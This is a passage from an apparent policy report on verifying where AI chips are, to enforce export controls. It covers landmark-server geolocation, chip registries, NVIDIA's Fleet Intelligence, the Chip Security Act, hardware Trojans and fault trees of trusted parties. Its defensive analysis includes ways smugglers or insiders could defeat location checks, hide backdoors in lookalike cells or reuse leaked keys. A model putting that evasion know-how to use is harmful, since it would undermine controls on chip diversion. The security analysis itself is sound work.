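A smuggler can also choose which location to fake. If 20 border regions each had one server, there would be a 33 per cent chance that at least one region was open to false clearance. If each region had three servers and clearance required two of them, the chance would be 2.3 per cent. The 40 extra servers would cost $80,000 to $260,000 a year at IAPS's prices, plus set-up. The higher figure is about a year's revenue from 15 chips at $2 an hour each, so cost is not a good reason to rely on one server per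 region.

Finding suitable places for the three servers is harder. The time limit near a border is short, so all three would have to be close to the chip. In a small city, they might share a building or a cable. Honest failures would also be less independent than assumed in the table, because a chip with a slow connection will reply slowly to all three.

### Three servers from one cloud company

The IAPS memo recommends renting landmark servers from cloud companies to save money. If one company hosts all three servers in a region, its administrators could control them without breaking into anything. A government could order the company to cooperate, and an attacker who stole the right administrator's password could gain the same control.

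Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone controls the company in this way, in addition to the 2 per cent chance of a separate attack on each server. Under the rule of two out of three, the chance of false clearance becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 per cent, about nine times as high as with fully independent servers. Three companies, each with the same 1 per cent risk, would bring it down to 0.26 per cent. The single company is worse than even these figures suggest, because if it hosts the whole network, every region becomes vulnerable at the same time.

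The memo proposes using several providers and regions to defend against attackers who flood the servers with traffic. This would also protect against a dishonest host if the decision rule took providers into account, for example by never letting two servers from the same company clear a chip. Using different companies isn't enough, since two of them may rent space from the same landlord or buy connections from the same carrier.

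### Locating a machine when some landmarks lie

The memo says that its system would stay accurate even if attackers compromised a fraction of the landmarks, without giving the fraction. It relies for this on a method that Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, developed at the company Witness Chain for blockchain networks, whose members have no reason to trust one another. Engineers call such a method Byzantine fault tolerant, meaning that it should work even if some participants lie in any way they like. It works roughly as follows:

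1. A machine claims a location. Every landmark within 2,000 kilometres of that place exchanges 20 signed messages with it.
2. Each landmark keeps the shortest delay and converts it into the greatest distance at which the machine could be.
3. For every compass direction from the claimed location, a coordinator calculates how far away the machine could be according to each landmark.
4. In each direction, the coordinator discards the smallest answers, up to the number of landmarks that might be lying.
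5. The largest distance left in any direction is the "uncertainty", the farthest that the machine could be from where it claims to be.

The coordinator discards small answers because a dishonest landmark must make a cheating machine seem close to the claimed location to help it. False answers that make the machine seem farther away only increase the uncertainty. If *n* landmarks take part and a fraction *β* may be dishonest, the result is the area inside at least (1 − *β*) × *n* of the circles around them.

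Sheng and colleagues prove that the machine's true location is always within the calculated uncertainty of the claimed location. The proof assumes that fewer than *β* × *n* of the participating landmarks are dishonest and that every honest landmark's estimate is at least the true distance. A private line faster than the calibration curve predicts would break the second condition even if no landmarks were dishonest.

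A landmark that doesn't answer counts as reporting a distance of zero, which is among the first values the coordinator discards. Breakdowns and deliberately false reports therefore count toward the same limit. If the system allowed for nine bad landmarks and nine were out of service, one other landmark reporting a false distance could affect the result.

### How many liars the method tolerates

*BFT-PoLoc* simulates up to 50 per cent dishonest landmarks, but the measured tolerance is far lower. Using 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues conclude that the system can tolerate 2 per cent being dishonest, with a 12 per cent error rate. They think it might tolerate 10 per cent if it ignored a 60-degree arc around the direction of greatest uncertainty.

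It isn't entirely clear what the 2 per cent figure measures, because the algorithm discards the smallest answers but the experiment is described as excluding the highest. The experiment also seems to test how much discarding answers reduces accuracy, rather than how the system performs against landmarks that coordinate false answers.

Ignoring an arc could be dangerous for export controls. The uncertainty will often be greatest in directions with few landmarks, and a regulator may have few or none inside the forbidden country. For a chip near the border, the ignored arc could point at that country.

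The method also assumes that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. The proof depends only on their number, but random scattering keeps their share roughly the same in every area. A state would concentrate on the servers that matter to it. Two per cent of 450 landmarks is nine servers. If all nine were among 30 landmarks checking a chip near a border, 30 per cent of that group would be dishonest.

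Shared hosts cause the same problem. For one set of tests, Sheng and colleagues rented 37 landmarks from four hosting companies. The paper doesn't report how many came from each company, but an even split would have given each one control of about a quarter of the network, well above the tolerance of 2 or even 10 per cent.

The results with honest landmarks are more encouraging. The team tested 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico that falsely claimed to be in the mainland United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 kilometres, so a 1,000-kilometre limit caught every one. The same limit rejected 5 per cent of honest machines with 450 landmarks, 15 per cent with 37 and 20 per cent with 22. With 450 landmarks, raising the limit to 1,500 kilometres reduced the share of honest machines rejected to 2 per cent but let through 10 per cent of the dishonest ones.

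These distances would be enough to tell Texas from Europe, but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad. Even with 450 landmarks, only about 45 per cent of honest machines had an uncertainty below 100 kilometres. The memo treats this result as similar to the European test's median error, but the uncertainty is a limit on how far a machine's claimed location could be from its true one, whereas the error is how far off the estimated location actually was.

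The system has no protection against a dishonest coordinator. The coordinator chooses the landmarks, stores their calibration curves and calculates the result, so it could clear any machine without corrupting any servers. The threat model covers dishonest machines and landmarks, but not a dishonest coordinator.

### Calibration data as a shared weakness

A two-out-of-three rule doesn't help if all three servers use the same bad calibration curve. If the curve makes every distance 30 per cent too short, each server could measure the delay perfectly and still clear a chip that was too far away.

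In the IAPS memo, the landmarks supply the measurements behind the curve and update it regularly as the internet changes. A group of dishonest landmarks could lower the curve by reporting slower connections than they have, because the genuinely fast connections would then fall into the 5 per cent that the curve leaves out. This is an inference from the memo's description, which does not cover false calibration data.

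Sheng and colleagues consider landmarks that claim to be farther apart than they are, which makes the internet appear faster and enlarges the circles in which a chip could be located. This mainly hurts honest owners. They propose removing the measurements with the greatest distance for their delay, but acknowledge that this can also remove honest measurements and leave the curve that converts delay to distance too low. That would be the more dangerous mistake for export controls. To compensate, they add a safety margin, 20 per cent in one example.

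They also describe a simpler version in which each landmark calibrates itself against a group of trusted servers. This prevents landmarks from corrupting one another's curves, but somebody has to choose and run the trusted servers. The system they built uses this version.

A fixed speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond needs no calibration data, but it clears fewer honest machines. In the American tests with 450 landmarks, 95 per cent of honest machines had an uncertainty below 1,000 kilometres with the learned curve, compared with 67 per cent with the fixed speed. A regulator could reasonably use the learned curve to decide which chips to investigate first, and require the fixed-speed bound before declaring a chip safe.

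### What a registry can record

IAPS suggests that a chip registry might hold each chip's serial number, its buyer and the country or place where it should be. It compares location checks to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones. With a registry, a regulator can check whether a chip is where it should be instead of searching the world for it. To pass the check, a smuggler in Kaliningrad would need chips registered somewhere nearby, such as Gdansk.

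This works only if the entries are correct. Neither IAPS document says who would enter a chip's first location or how anyone would check it. If the buyer supplies it, a smuggler can name a city near the intended destination before the chip leaves the factory. If the manufacturer takes it from shipping records, the entry may be correct at delivery but wrong a month later.

The IAPS memo proposes requiring owners to report when they resell or retire a chip. A smuggler wouldn't comply, and a timing check might not detect the unreported sale. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sold its chips to another company in the same data centre, the delays would stay the same, but the registry would list the wrong owner. Falsely reporting a chip as scrapped would be even more useful to a smuggler, because nobody expects a scrapped chip to respond. The registry should therefore keep the identities of scrapped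 chips and treat any later response from one as suspicious.

A shell company causes a different problem because its registry entry can be accurate. The Malaysian shell company in the CNAS case really was the buyer, so a registry would have recorded its name and address without revealing who was behind it. As an indication of the possible scale, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's summary of an NBC report (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026).

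A chip's location also does not reveal who uses it over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that, before allocating chips, NVIDIA now asks cloud companies for lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs. Such lists could help identify shell companies, but they also give NVIDIA detailed knowledge of its customers' business.

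Somebody must be able to update the registry, because clerks make mistakes and owners move. But anyone who can edit an entry can also make a smuggled chip look legal by changing its registered location. One safeguard, which neither IAPS document proposes, would be to keep every old entry and require two organisations to approve each change, such as the manufacturer and the government of the country where the chip is. Owners would also need a way to challenge entries, because a typing error in another country could make an honest company look like a smuggler.

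### NVIDIA as operator

In 2024, IAPS left open whether chip manufacturers or government agencies should verify chip locations. By the end of 2026, NVIDIA was verifying them with a tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, it announced that the tool would be compulsory for younger cloud companies outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that NVIDIA is also setting up a team for national security and global intelligence.

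*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), says NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It adds that NVIDIA hasn't explained whether the requirement to deploy its GPU location software applies to equipment already installed, and that the software is neither a built-in GPS receiver nor a remote off-switch. A mistaken result would therefore not stop a data centre immediately, but it could still harm the customer, because NVIDIA decides who gets its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

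NVIDIA would have practical advantages in running the landmarks because it already knows its chips' identities, has servers to measure delays and can threaten to withhold future deliveries. But it also certifies the chips' keys and publishes the reference values for their firmware. If it ran the location check too, a dishonest employee or a serious break-in could affect the keys, the reference values and the location check. Three landmarks run by NVIDIA would share a single point of failure, as would three servers from one cloud company.

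NVIDIA also has conflicting interests, because it wants to avoid penalties for illegal exports but may lose a customer each time it discovers smuggling. A new head of compliance will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Access to the board should make it harder for sales managers to suppress an inconvenient result, but it doesn't replace an outside check. Government audits could provide one if the auditors could see the raw delay measurements as well as NVIDIA's conclusions.

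### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

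The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the possibilities as inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Signals rely on the landmark server's operator and inspections on the inspector, while statements rely on the company that might be smuggling, backed only by the penalty for lying.

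Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The objection is sound, because an operator who knows the inspection date can prepare for it. But the text doesn't forbid surprise inspections, so the Commerce Department could still order them.

The requirement that techniques be feasible on the day of enactment may favour NVIDIA, because the Commerce Department might accept the system NVIDIA already runs. NVIDIA would then be checking its own customers to satisfy a legal duty. According to Sputnik's summary, three developers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that they supported the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it.

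The Chip Security Act was close to passage at the beginning of December but was not yet law. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first public sign of support. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three bills, including the Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final wording could still differ from the March version.

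The next table compares who would be responsible under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who checks locations | Who holds the data | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS report (2024) | Manufacturers or government agencies, left open | Not settled | Left open, with a call for oversight |
| IAPS memo | Landmarks with no named operator | Landmarks share results, but no final holder named | Nobody named, though repeated checks should reduce mistakes |
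| Fleet Intelligence | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, with possible government audits | No appeal described in 凤凰网's account |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 version | Depends on the mechanism that the Commerce Department chooses | Not settled by the provisions that Rehman quotes | Not settled by those provisions |

The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps when it writes the detailed rules. It might, for instance, give an owner whose chip failed the location check the right to see the measurements and ask someone else to check them. The signed messages in *BFT-PoLoc* would help, because they prove that the chip and the landmark exchanged a challenge and a reply. But they can't prove how long the reply took, since the landmark itself reports that time. A fair appeal would therefore need a new measurement from servers that the original operator doesn't control.

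## Chip designers, foundries and hidden backdoors

Security researchers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. If someone weakened a chip before it left the factory, its signatures, operation counts and licence checks may all be unreliable, even if its enclosure is intact. Independent servers can repeat a suspicious location check, but they still rely on responses from the same chip.

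### From design file to delivery

Most companies that design advanced chips don't make them. The designer describes what the circuit should do, often using ready-made blocks from other firms. Design software translates the description into a layout of standard cells, small units that each perform a simple logical operation. The designer sends the layout to a foundry such as TSMC, which turns it into masks, the stencils used to print the pattern onto silicon. The chips are then tested, packaged, loaded with keys and firmware, and delivered.

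*A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, considers the design stage particularly vulnerable because designers rely on other companies' design blocks and software. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) also includes provisioning and deployment, which follow manufacture, in the supply chain. The next table follows a guarantee processor or security module through these stages. Its last column is inferred from how each stage works.

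| Step | Who could introduce a flaw | Chips that the flaw could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | The designer or a supplier of blocks | Every chip of that design, and other products with the same block |
| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who alters the designer's copy | Every chip of that design |
| Layout transfer and masks | Anyone who can change the files, or the foundry | Every chip made with those masks |
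| Processing of the silicon | The foundry | One batch or the whole run |
| Packaging and testing | The assembly company | One chip, one batch or the whole run |
| Loading of keys | The manufacturer | One chip, or all of them if someone copies every key |
| Firmware signing | The manufacturer | Every chip that accepts the firmware, including chips sold earlier |
| Delivery | Carriers and resellers | The chips in one shipment |

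A new signed version can remove a firmware flaw, but nobody can patch the silicon.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious state threat than attacks on individual chips. In the cost formula, one successful change to the masks makes *c* almost zero. Such a compromise may not require a state. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same foundry's library. A single employee with access to the files could do this, and the foundry would then produce the altered chip by its normal process.

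Petrie and Aarne point out that if the guarantee processor shares a mask with the AI chip, nobody can divert unprotected chips before the processor is added. A processor added later needs extra supply-chain security. But with a shared mask, the company that makes the AI chip also makes the processor meant to check it.

### A designer with several jobs

CNAS expects the companies that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the development work, and the manufacturer might also issue the operating licences. According to Ansari, RAND's working paper describes security features already in the H100, including keys fused into the chip during manufacture. If a regulator relied on those features, NVIDIA would design the security, hold most of the keys and sell the chip.

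CNAS also proposes that the Commerce Department promise chip companies future access to export markets if they add specified security features. This would fund the work without public money, but a company that later found a flaw might lose those export sales, so it would have a reason not to disclose it.

CNAS recommends that the US cybersecurity agency CISA look for flaws independently by running bug bounties and hiring teams to attack the chips. Such tests are good at finding ordinary mistakes but much less likely to find a Trojan that stays dormant until it receives a particular signal. If the signal were one specific 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second might need 585 years to find it.

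In export control, the designer's home government could also plant a Trojan more easily than any smuggler. CNAS notes that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, which makes it easier for them to agree on a common mechanism. Because of this control, a buyer outside the alliance has no independent source of equally good chips.

### Weaknesses that are part of the design

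An attacker who helps to design a mechanism may not need to alter anything later. Petrie and Aarne are most concerned about complex parts whose designs can't be mathematically proven to meet their specifications. They suggest that a state might design an enclosure that is vulnerable to one kind of laser, or an Interlock whose electrical signals interfere with one another under specific conditions. The state would then know how to defeat every chip, even though each one matched the approved design.

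Aarne and Petrie cite as precedents the suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The DES case shows how hard it is to judge a designer's motives. The agency's unexplained changes to some of the cipher's tables aroused suspicion for years, but they turned out to strengthen it against an attack that academic researchers had not yet discovered. The cipher's real weakness was its short key, whose length was public. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random-number generator, and whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret value that let them predict its output.

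Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the parts together and justify every choice. This should work fairly well for the guarantee processor's logic, which experts can check against a specification. The enclosure is harder because physical security is a less established science, and a designer could give a plausible reason for choosing a material that also has a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie think that sufficiently suspicious states may refuse to adapt any existing design and insist on a new one.

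### Comparing chips with the published design

Open designs help only if the factory builds what the designer published. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest scanning randomly chosen chips. A laboratory removes material from the back of the chip, photographs the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and uses software to compare each cell with the layout.

*Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a 2023 publication from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test of this method on chips from four manufacturing generations. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files instead. The others, who didn't know what the changes were or where to look, found 37 of the 40. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, where one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

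The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. That number is manageable for a small processor, but an H100 has 80 billion transistors. If only a tenth of them were in standard cells of ten transistors each, the same error rate would produce about 270,000 false alarms. This illustrative figure supports flexHEG's plan to put the checks in a small, separate processor.

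Dorschel and colleagues asked whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They combined many images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside the cells. This method caught every change in the 2023 test. However, in all four generations they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. Most were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. The smallest generation was much more susceptible to this confusion.

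In a demonstration, Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to put a backdoor into Ibex, an open-source processor core. The backdoor gives an attacker higher access rights, and this type of scan can't reveal it. OpenTitan, one of the open security designs that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a basis for flexHEG, uses Ibex. A clean scan would therefore not prove that a factory had built OpenTitan faithfully, though the result is not a flaw in the published design.

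A designer can defend against such substitutions by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and avoiding them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have minimal effect on the chip's size and speed. More expensive imaging might also distinguish some of the pairs, and electrical tests, which they did not try, might catch some substitutions. However, they assume the designer is honest, and a dishonest one could leave the lookalike cells in.

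Another option is to make the guarantee processor a separate chip with larger, older features that are easier to inspect. This would lose the advantage of sharing a mask with the AI chip. It would also make the processor slower, which would limit how much of the AI chip's work it could recheck.

A laboratory scanning a chip needs the final layout, not just the published logic. The layout includes the foundry's own cells, which foundries usually keep confidential. Somebody must also check that the design software translated the logic into that layout correctly. *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing network HiPEAC, lists complete checks from specification to finished device among the methods researchers still need to develop.

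### How many chips to scan

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If each chip has a probability *p* of selection and an attacker has altered *n* chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 chips were altered and a laboratory imaged every selected chip in detail, the chance of photographing an altered one would be 63 per cent. To save money, Aarne and Petrie would allow the laboratory to do the detailed imaging on only some of the selected chips. If it imaged half of them, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. With half imaged and only 100 altered chips, it would be 5 per cent.

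They also propose giving each customer a random selection of chips, so that an attacker can't arrange to buy the altered ones. If 1,000 chips in a run of a million were altered, a customer who bought 16,000 would receive about 16 of them. Those 16 might be enough to steal a model but not to escape a limit on training.

These calculations apply to a flaw in one batch. A change to the masks affects every chip, so scanning one chip would find it if the method could detect it. If the change used lookalike cells, the same scan would miss it on every chip. For the most damaging attacks, the quality of the scan therefore matters much more than the number of chips scanned.

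Scanning also destroys the chip, so other parties have to take the laboratory's word for what it found. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a research forum for blockchain developers, raises the possibility of stopping halfway and keeping the remains as evidence. The laboratory would then have to prove which chip the remains came from, and the discussion did not produce a protocol. A second laboratory can check an alleged flaw in the masks by scanning another chip, but a dispute over a flaw in only a few chips may be impossible to settle once the evidence is gone.

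Aarne and Petrie propose many safeguards at the factory, including cameras, representatives of each bloc, machines locked to the approved design, and testing by a different organisation from the manufacturer. They would also pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the process. They expect these measures to make attacking production harder than attacking chips in other ways. That is plausible for a factory that makes only guarantee processors, but the safeguards would be much harder to arrange at a commercial foundry that produces many secret designs for competing customers.

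Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers, with the strictest checks for the most important chips. Withers helped to propose on-chip governance as a co-author of the 2024 CNAS report, which covers the supply chain in less detail.

### Circuits that the factory doesn't know

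Petrie and Aarne's second defence is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a large grid of general-purpose cells. The user sets the connections between the cells after manufacture by loading a configuration file. The factory makes the same chip whatever the customer plans to use it for.

An attacker at the foundry therefore doesn't know which cells will hold the licence check or the operation counter. The user can move them by loading a different configuration that does the same job, which makes many Trojans impractical. The regular grid may also be easier to inspect than an ordinary processor, and outsiders can audit the configuration file.

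The fixed circuit that loads the configuration and checks its signature must then be trusted, because a Trojan there could accept a forged file regardless of where the other circuits were placed. Anyone who stole the signing key could also replace the whole guarantee processor without altering the silicon. The software that turns the published logic into a configuration must be trusted too, and it usually comes from the FPGA's maker.

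*Securing a Silicon Pathway*, a paper on the FPGA supply chain, recommends long-term investment in the chips' technical security and a stockpile in case supplies are interrupted. Both recommendations suggest that FPGAs would make a poor foundation if a regulator just bought them on the open market. FPGAs seem more useful as one of several kinds of processor, because an attack on a fixed circuit probably wouldn't also work on an FPGA.

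### Three makers and one vote

The third defence is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the result that at least two produce. Engineers already use a similar arrangement to protect safety systems against random faults. Unlike a random fault, a backdoor can be designed to produce a wrong answer at a chosen moment.

Suppose that each maker independently has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. The next table compares three arrangements using this invented figure.

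| Arrangement | Dishonest makers needed to loosen the rules | Dishonest makers needed to block the chip by voting | Chance that the rules can be loosened | Chance of at least one dishonest maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three, with two outvoting one | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 14.3% |

When three processors from different makers vote, a single dishonest maker can neither relax the rules nor stop the chip through its vote. But using three makers instead of one almost triples the chance that a dishonest maker has a component inside the enclosure. Voting controls only the processors' answers, so it can't stop one of them from copying secrets it needs for its work or physically disturbing the AI chip next to it. Petrie and Aarne therefore warn that extra suppliers may increase the risk of sabotage. Giving each processor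 as little data and power as possible would reduce the danger.

The three makers also have to be independent of one another, and a buyer may not notice if they use the same foundry, design software or published logic. If someone had a separate 1 per cent chance of compromising a foundry all three shared, the chance of loosened rules would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent. A mistake in a shared specification would be worse, because all three processors would agree on the wrong answer.

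Finally, a circuit has to count the three processors' votes, and if one company makes that circuit, the company could design it to ignore them. The circuit can be very simple, which makes it much easier to inspect than a processor, but it still needs protection. For their version with two processors, Aarne and Petrie say that the rival blocs would need an enclosure they both trust around the part that compares the answers. If they can't agree on one, each bloc could build its own and put one inside the other, though every extra wall would make it harder to remove the heat.

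### The argument over NVIDIA's chips

The dispute over the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, shows what happens when a buyer has none of these checks. After Chinese authorities questioned the company about alleged backdoors in July 2025, NVIDIA published a statement that its chips contain no "kill switches" or encrypted backdoors. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that NVIDIA also explained in the statement why it considers both a bad idea for GPUs. The site suggests that the Chip Security Act had fuelled the Chinese concerns.

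Transformer writes that NVIDIA saw backdoors and chip tracking as one problem because either could make foreign customers stop trusting the company. Other opponents of the Act argued that foreign governments might turn to Huawei if American chips had surveillance features.

Supporters of location checks reply that delay-based checks need no backdoor or kill switch, and that the Act requires neither. Petrie told Transformer that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the necessary key is already in the processors. (Transformer discloses that its publisher receives funding from the Future of Life Institute, where Petrie worked.) CNAS similarly argues that on-chip governance in general requires no secret monitoring. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from IFP, another Washington think tank, argues that publicly funded, open research could produce verification that preserves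 privacy.

The supporters are right that attestation doesn't need hidden access to the owner's data. The owner can see each request and decline to answer it, although the chip will then fail the check. But this reply doesn't cover operating licences. A licence isn't a backdoor if the buyer knows about it, but it is a kill switch in the ordinary sense. NVIDIA's objection therefore applies much more to CNAS's licences and Petrie's embedded off-switches, which somebody could misuse, than to location checks.

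The Chinese authorities asked whether the H20 had functions that NVIDIA hadn't disclosed. NVIDIA can't settle that question by explaining how attestation works or by denying that such functions exist. It has a strong commercial reason to keep backdoors out, since the discovery of one could ruin its foreign sales, but a suspicious government will want better evidence than that.

NVIDIA has since become less opposed to tracking and now requires some foreign customers to install Fleet Intelligence. These customers know they are installing it, so it isn't a backdoor. The requirement shows that NVIDIA now thinks it can sell chips and track them openly, but it isn't evidence for or against hidden circuits.

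Chinese laboratories could open an H20 and photograph it, but without NVIDIA's layout they would have nothing to compare the images with. NVIDIA is unlikely to give a foreign government its most valuable files. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verifiers and ways of sharing data without revealing trade secrets. A verifier could hold the layout in confidence, scan chips the buyer chose at random, and report whether they matched. This would require China to trust the verifier's report and NVIDIA to trust the verifier's staff with the layout. They might agree to this for a small security processor long before NVIDIA would allow it for a whole AI chip.

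## How the trusted parts depend on one another

A neutral verifier could confirm that a factory built a security processor correctly, but the processor would still rely on keys somebody issued and rules somebody signed. The damage one dishonest party can do therefore depends on how the parts are connected as well as how strong each part is.

### Who examined which party

The next table applies the four-degree scale to ten trusted parties. "Assumed" is short for "named as an assumption" and also includes parties that a document plainly relies on. Page numbers refer to the 2024 IAPS report and to *Part II* of the flexHEG reports by Petrie and Aarne. The CNAS column covers only that report's executive summary, which consists of findings and recommendations, and the RAND column covers only what Ansari and Petrie report about the 2024 working paper. A dash in either column therefore does not show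 that the full document omits the party.

| Trusted party | CNAS (summary) | RAND (as reported) | IAPS (2024) | FlexHEG *Part II* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key issuer | – | Named: manufacturer fuses keys into the chip | Key assumed secret (p. 20), issuer not named | Partly analysed (p. 25, note 9) |
| Attestation service | Verifier assumed (findings) | – | Assumed: landmarks authenticate chips (p. 35) | Assumed (p. 25) |
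| Licence and update signers | Assumed (findings) | Named: a regulator signs | Out of scope (p. 9, note 20) | Misuse analysed (p. 36), key theft only named (p. 55) |
| Clock source | – | Several counter readings compared | Chip's clock questioned, server's assumed (p. 35) | Clock assumed (p. 14), saved-up counter time analysed (p. 38) |
| Enclosure maker | Assumed (recommendations) | – | Not named | Analysed (p. 56) |
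| Inspectors | Assumed (findings) | – | Assumed, as investigators (p. 9) | Assumed (pp. 55–57) |
| Data auditors | – | – | Not needed | Assumed (p. 34) |
| Landmark operators | – | – | Server capture analysed (pp. 26–27), operator left open (p. 36) | Not needed |
| Registry keeper | Assumed (findings) | – | Assumed (pp. 8, 29) | Not named |
| Designer and foundry | Assumed, though tests of chips proposed (recommendations) | – | Assumed (p. 10) | Analysed (pp. 14–15, 56–57) |

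No entry reaches "tested". The published tests of attestation, chip scans and workload classifiers came from other researchers.

The parties that supply hardware received the closest scrutiny, at least in the flexHEG work. Inspectors, auditors, registry keepers and others who supply judgements or records mostly received less. This is most worrying for inspectors, because all three documents rely on inspections or investigations where the technology is not enough, and all assume that the inspectors are honest.

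### A fault tree for the location check

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it. Any one of the failures under an "or" branch is enough, while all of those under an "and" branch have to happen. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone can cause the unwanted event.

The tree below, inferred from the published designs, shows how a regulator could accept a forbidden chip as compliant. In this example, the chip is in Shanghai, its owner may use it only in Japan, and the regulator relies entirely on a location check.

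```
A forbidden chip passes the location check
OR
├─ Another machine answers with the chip's identity key
│  OR
│  ├─ the owner extracts the key from the chip
│  ├─ the key issuer keeps or leaks a copy
│  ├─ the designer or foundry builds in a way to read it
│  └─ the firmware signer approves code that reveals it
├─ The landmark network reports too short a delay
│  OR
│  ├─ the network's operator falsifies the result
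│  ├─ the signer of the servers' software alters them all
│  └─ AND: an attacker controls two of the three servers
├─ The signal travels faster than the regulator assumed
└─ The registry keeper changes where the chip may be
```

Nearly every branch is an "or", so each of six trusted parties could cause the event alone: the key issuer, the designer or foundry, the firmware signer, the network's operator, the signer of the servers' software and the registry keeper. The only "and" branch exists because two of three servers must agree.

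Suppose that each of the six has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, which is an invented figure. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 per cent. A single landmark server with a 2 per cent chance of capture would raise the total to 7.7 per cent. Replacing it with three servers, two of which must agree, would bring the total down to 6.0 per cent. The better rule makes false clearance through captured servers about 17 times less likely, yet it removes less than a quarter of the overall risk. IAPS analysed the capture of servers more closely than any other trusted party's failure, and further work on that branch would soon stop helping much.

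### Adding a licence and a workload attestation

If the regulator also requires an operating licence and a workload attestation (a signed report of what the chip has computed), a forbidden chip has to get past all three checks. This adds a large "and" branch to the tree, but some failures can defeat all three checks at once.

```
A forbidden chip passes all three checks
OR
├─ AND
│  ├─ the location check misses it
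│  ├─ the licence signer renews its licence
│  └─ the workload attestation does not expose it
└─ One failure defeats every check
   OR
   ├─ the key issuer keeps or leaks a copy of the chip's key
   ├─ the designer or foundry weakens the chip
   └─ the firmware signer approves altered firmware
```

For example, a computer in Osaka with a copy of the Shanghai chip's identity key can answer the chip's location check and sign a false report of harmless work. The chip then appears to be in Japan and obeying the rules, so the licence signer signs a genuine licence for it. Licences may travel by any route, so the owner can pass this one on to the real chip without breaking the licence scheme or attacking a landmark server.

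The "and" branch also protects less than it seems to, because the three checks test different things. A chip in Shanghai that does only modest, permitted work would pass an honest workload attestation, and the licence signer may know nothing about the chip except the result of the location check. The location check would then be the regulator's only independent way to detect this violation.

Petrie and Aarne suggest connecting a licence to a workload check in a similar way, so that a chip gets a new licence only after auditors have received evidence that it obeyed the rules. This makes sense for enforcement, because evidence of a violation would otherwise have no automatic consequence. But a licence that follows automatically from another check adds no new evidence unless the signer also consults another source, such as a recent inspection report.

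The next table, also an inference, shows when one party's failure is enough to get the chip in Shanghai accepted.

| Party that fails | Location check alone | Three checks, each with its own evidence of location | Three checks, but the other two rely on the location result |
|---|---|---|---|
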